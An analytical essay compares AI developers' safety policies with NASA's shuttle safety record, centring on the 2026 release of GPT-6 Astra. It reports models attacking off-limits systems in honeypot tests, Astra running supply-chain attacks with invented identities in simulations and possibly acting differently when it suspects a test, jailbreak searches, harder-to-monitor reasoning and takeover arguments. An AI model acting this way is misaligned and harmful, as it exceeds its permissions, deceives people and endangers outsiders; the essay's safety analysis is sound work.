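Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for managing severe risks. The policy originally committed the company to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

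Competition was part of Anthropic's justification for dropping its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained through four further revisions up to July.

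The argument has some force, because in the table a firm that pauses alone loses market share and still faces the risk its rival creates. But every competitor can reason the same way, so a promise that lapses whenever rivals continue offers little protection during a race.

OpenAI wrote a narrower exception. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to use competition as an excuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

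### The pressure on NASA

The pressure on NASA came from its budget and schedule rather than from a rival. Chaikin recalls that NASA had promised Congress the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and affordable, which required an unrealistic number of flights. Grounding the shuttle weakened NASA's case for its budget. Thiokol, which reversed its advice the night before the Challenger launch, had only one customer for its boosters.

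The lack of a rival helps explain why NASA could ground the shuttle for so long after each accident. Congress kept funding the program while it was idle and paid for a new orbiter to replace Challenger. No investor or customer can excuse the whole AI industry from competition in the same way, which makes a 32-month stoppage a less realistic model for AI companies. But competition also strengthens the shuttle warning about production pressure, because schedules and promises were enough to keep the shuttle flying before the accidents, and AI companies have rivals as well as deadlines.

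The race to the Moon is a better test of whether a competitor can stop. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months, despite competition from the Soviet Union and President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade, which it still met. NASA used the time to redesign the spacecraft and kept launching rockets without crews, much as AI companies continue some research during a pause. It was also lucky that Soviet crewed flights stopped during the same period. A Soviet cosmonaut died in a crash in April 1967, and the Soviet Union did not fly another crew until October 1968, the same month as NASA.

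### Governments' power to stop a model

A government could change the incentives by penalizing any firm that continues. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 point would make pausing the better choice for both firms. The penalty has to apply to every competitor, because stopping only one firm gives its market to the other.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) suspected that officials had misunderstood one of the models, Fable, which was more likely than the related model Mythos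 to refuse to turn software flaws into attacks.

The order showed that a company's release decision need not be final. NASA had no comparable regulator, and nobody outside the agency and its contractors reviewed the decision to launch Challenger. But controlling releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began a week after Anthropic's models returned and mainly involved a prototype that was never for sale.

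Companies can be sued over harm that occurs during testing. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged in hindsight that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner, but the state would still have to prove its case. A suit comes too late to prevent the harm it concerns, but the prospect of one could make companies more careful about tests that no release rule covers.

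Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues would distinguish learning from drift by what prompts a company to revise its rules, with safety findings indicating learning and competitors' moves indicating drift. They expect a drifting company's rules to become more permissive and its exceptions for competition more entrenched. A company that is learning should qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards.

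By this standard, Anthropic's February revision looks like drift, since the company removed a promise to pause and cited competitors as a reason. But the evidence is mixed, because the new policy also provides for risk reports and external review.

OpenAI's changes in August look more like learning. It began to require monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the work requires. If staff cannot determine within 30 minutes whether one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and its existing rules already required it to act on Astra.

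Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify. No incident at Anthropic prompted it, but Amodei had given the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. A rival's accident reveals a danger and may also slow the rival, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

NASA's history shows another problem with the test. Its O-ring waivers followed engineering evidence and involved no competitor, so if we judge the changes only by what prompted them, NASA was learning. But it kept responding to bad news by loosening its limits, which was the sign of drift, or normalization of deviance.

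Whether a change strengthens or weakens safeguards therefore matters at least as much as why it was made. OpenAI has said it will revise its Preparedness Framework, and it will find its August safeguards harder to keep if a competitor releases an equally capable model without them.

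## The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: safety margins and irreversible harm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model could attack well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The company justified the release by citing its safeguards and tests in which Astra did much better than an earlier model. Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials also relied on a test result, which they described as a "safety factor of three". Engineers use that term for a specific ratio, and neither NASA's figure nor OpenAI's results give that ratio.

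### The factor of safety and NASA's "three"

The factor of safety is the load at which something fails divided by the load engineers expect it to bear. A bridge that has to carry 10 tonnes and would collapse at 30 has a factor of three. Its safety margin is the difference, 20 tonnes, which allows for unexpectedly heavy lorries, flaws in the steel and mistakes in the calculations.

On a cold shuttle flight in January 1985, hot gas eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seal to erode at all. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design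 has failed and has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

NASA's comparison showed how much deeper the erosion could have gone on that flight. But a factor of safety also requires engineers to know what load to expect, and nobody could predict the next flight's erosion. NASA's formula for it was a curve fitted to data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value. Doubling the erosion would have halved the supposed factor from 3 to 1.5, before any allowance for the unpredictable jets of gas through holes in the putty. The ring that failed to seal in April 1985, in another type of joint, had eroded by nearly twice the maximum Thiokol had calculated.

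Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the certified time, a factor of two. Engineers then found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for those blades. Keeping the factor of two would have set the limit at about 690 seconds. Later experiments produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds, which reduced the factor to 0.84. NASA argued that a crack was a maintenance problem and only a broken blade was a failure. Feynman accepted that this might be true, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades, but he doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough.

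Working engineers told Feynman that the chance of losing a shuttle was roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, with two losses, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39 percent. Both calculations assume that the risk stayed constant, although NASA changed the shuttle after each accident.

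All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had returned safely, but that record alone could not establish that the failure rate was low. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 24 flights, that is about 12 percent. Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. They argued that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

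### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security before confirming the rating and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

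On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and no advice on how to attack it. Within 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven that Irregular classed as "Elite" and never broke into a fully hardened target.

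A Critical model needs safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions. These are some of the results OpenAI published on both.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber requests refused despite attempts to trick the model | 59% | 91.5% |
| Runs in which the model attacked an off-limits system | 56% | None |
| Severe misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

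The first row covers jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's attackers designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, which somewhat favors Astra in the comparison, although half came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. The second row is a honeypot test, which uses a tempting target as a trap. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the July break-in, and planted an easier way to an answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. For the third row, OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had another model look for misconduct.

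OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI released the model after its internal Safety Advisory Group considered a confidential report and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Like NASA's flight readiness review, this process left the decision with the organisation that wanted to launch. However, OpenAI published far more of its unfavourable evidence than NASA's top-level reviewers saw about the O-rings.

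### Why these figures are not margins

An attacker can try again after a refusal, so a refusal rate of 91.5 percent leaves a smaller safety margin than it suggests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success and refusals were the only safeguard, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. OpenAI gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4 percent for the refusal rate, which corresponds to a range of 44 to 71 percent for ten attempts. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives more than 99 percent.

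Real attempts are not independent. Ten versions of an ineffective attack may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the calculation suggests. OpenAI recognises the problem, and in another test it counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attack in a series. But a refusal rate still measures only the share of certain prompts that the model resisted. A factor of safety would compare the effort attackers need to succeed with the effort they will make, and a refusal rate gives neither.

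Engineers can estimate the load on a bridge from the weight of traffic, but attackers deliberately look for the request that a model handles worst. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works on many requests, other people can use it too, because they all have access to the same model. The average refusal rate then matters less than how hard it is to find such a jailbreak.

OpenAI came closer to measuring that cost when it searched for jailbreaks itself. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only those used to run the model under attack. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would have cost $400,000, which is well within a government's means. Outsiders would probably have to spend more, because OpenAI's testers could see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections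 against them. Four private firms also searched and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. How reassuring that is depends partly on those criteria, just as the significance of NASA's cracked blades depended partly on how NASA defined failure.

The honeypot test found no attacks, but like NASA's 24 safe flights, that result cannot rule out a low failure rate. If OpenAI had run the test 300 times without an attack, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 10,000 attacks in a million similar situations. This calculation also assumes that real situations resemble the test. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and could not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

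Another test soon justified that caution. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked external open-source projects, sometimes inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 in 500. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a higher rate at the end of September. No real systems were involved, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it might have behaved differently elsewhere. OpenAI included the first of these results in its system card, beside the zero from its own honeypot test.

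### Layers, limited access and early thresholds

Defenders of the release can fairly reply that Astra has safeguards besides refusals. Automated filters check conversations for signs of misuse, a separate monitor can stop Astra if it seems to be acting without permission, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. If a filter missed 5 percent of the requests that got past Astra's refusals, an attacker's chance of success in ten attempts would fall from 59 percent to about 4 percent.

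That figure depends on the layers failing for different reasons. The shuttle's backup O-ring could fail for the same reason as the first, because both sat in the same joint and stiffened in the cold. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as routine security work could likewise get past both the model and the filter. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its filters. It has also tested jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, which gives better evidence about a shared weakness than multiplying their separate failure rates.

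Limits on access instead reduce the load. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. In one evaluation, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue access. Most users therefore cannot easily get the help that a defender can. This gap also makes a defender's account worth stealing, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

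A capability threshold can provide a safety margin if a company sets it low enough. The margin is the time between a model crossing the threshold and becoming able to cause severe harm, and it shrinks when models improve quickly. OpenAI began to treat Astra as potentially Critical nearly four weeks before release, while it was still gathering evidence, and gave it the rating even though Irregular had not seen it defeat a fully hardened target. Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, but with Astra, uncertainty about the danger was enough to bring in stricter controls.

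The AI Security Institute's December results suggest that the safety margin is shrinking. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two models have since broken into a much better protected network in which the institute had planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the network to hold for much longer.

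The institute said these results support the Critical rating for both models. The results do not measure the safeguards on the public versions, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards. The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The test does indicate how much now depends on the safeguards, since someone who defeated all of them might get the work of a skilled attacker for less than $200.

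### Who bears the risk

The people most exposed to a shuttle failure were the crew, who had agreed to fly. Their consent was poorly informed, because NASA had not told Challenger's crew, which included the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, about the argument over the seals. Motherboard quotes Feynman's view that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and that NASA's exaggerated claims had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner.

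People on the ground faced much less danger than the crews. Columbia's debris fell across Texas and Louisiana without injuring anyone. The risk to outsiders would have been greater on planned flights carrying plutonium to power space probes, since an accident could have spread radioactive material. In its safety analysis for those flights, NASA wrote that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". That confidence was least justified on these flights because an accident could have harmed people who had never agreed to the risk.

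Astra mainly puts outsiders at risk. OpenAI's scenarios for severe harm include a self-spreading program in a widely used system, the disruption of power or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The victims might never have used an OpenAI product. Unlike astronauts, they did not accept the risk, and they have no say in OpenAI's decision to release a model. This strengthens the lesson of the shuttle disasters, because a company may not simply impose on strangers a risk that a test pilot could reasonably choose to take.

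Outsiders also benefit when defenders use Astra to find and repair software flaws, and refusing to release it would delay those repairs. A hospital's software could become safer even if nobody there had heard of the model. But the people who benefit may not be the people harmed, and some harm is permanent. OpenAI can withdraw a model that misbehaves, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that cannot stop an attack program that already runs without the model. Backups can restore damaged files, but not the privacy of stolen medical records or the life of a patient who dies when a hospital's systems fail.

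The option to delay a release is also worth more when a mistake would be irreversible, as it was on the eve of the Challenger launch. If OpenAI delays a release by a month and the model proves safe, it loses a month of sales and defenders lose a month of use. If it releases a dangerous model too early, it may have no chance to undo the harm. However, a delay achieves little if nobody uses the time to learn more.

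### One try or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the greatest danger lies in having only one try. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare building such an AI to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach for repairs once it is in space. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. They argue that developers can likewise test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them. The decisive test comes when it is strong enough, and if it then turns against people, nobody will be left to correct the design.

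If Yudkowsky and Soares are right to expect no second attempt with superhuman AI, the shuttle comparison is too reassuring. NASA redesigned the O-ring joint after Challenger and flew again, and even the team that lost the Mars probe could learn from the failure. A critic can answer that companies release a series of gradually stronger models and learn from each one's failures, as OpenAI did after July. The dispute is over whether those lessons still hold for a system that can defeat every attempt to control it.

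In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In cybersecurity, resilience includes repairing flaws quickly, keeping backups and dividing networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. These measures help against any attacker, including one using a model whose developer has no safeguards.

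For Astra, resilience is the more relevant argument. A society could rebuild after most of the severe harms OpenAI describes, but how badly people suffered would depend heavily on their preparation. Preparation would be little help against an AI that could defeat all human defences. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a system is coming, no number of successful releases like Astra's would show that developers were ready for it.

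Resilience also takes time to build. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network that the two Astra models broke into, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, although active defenders might have stopped the models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.
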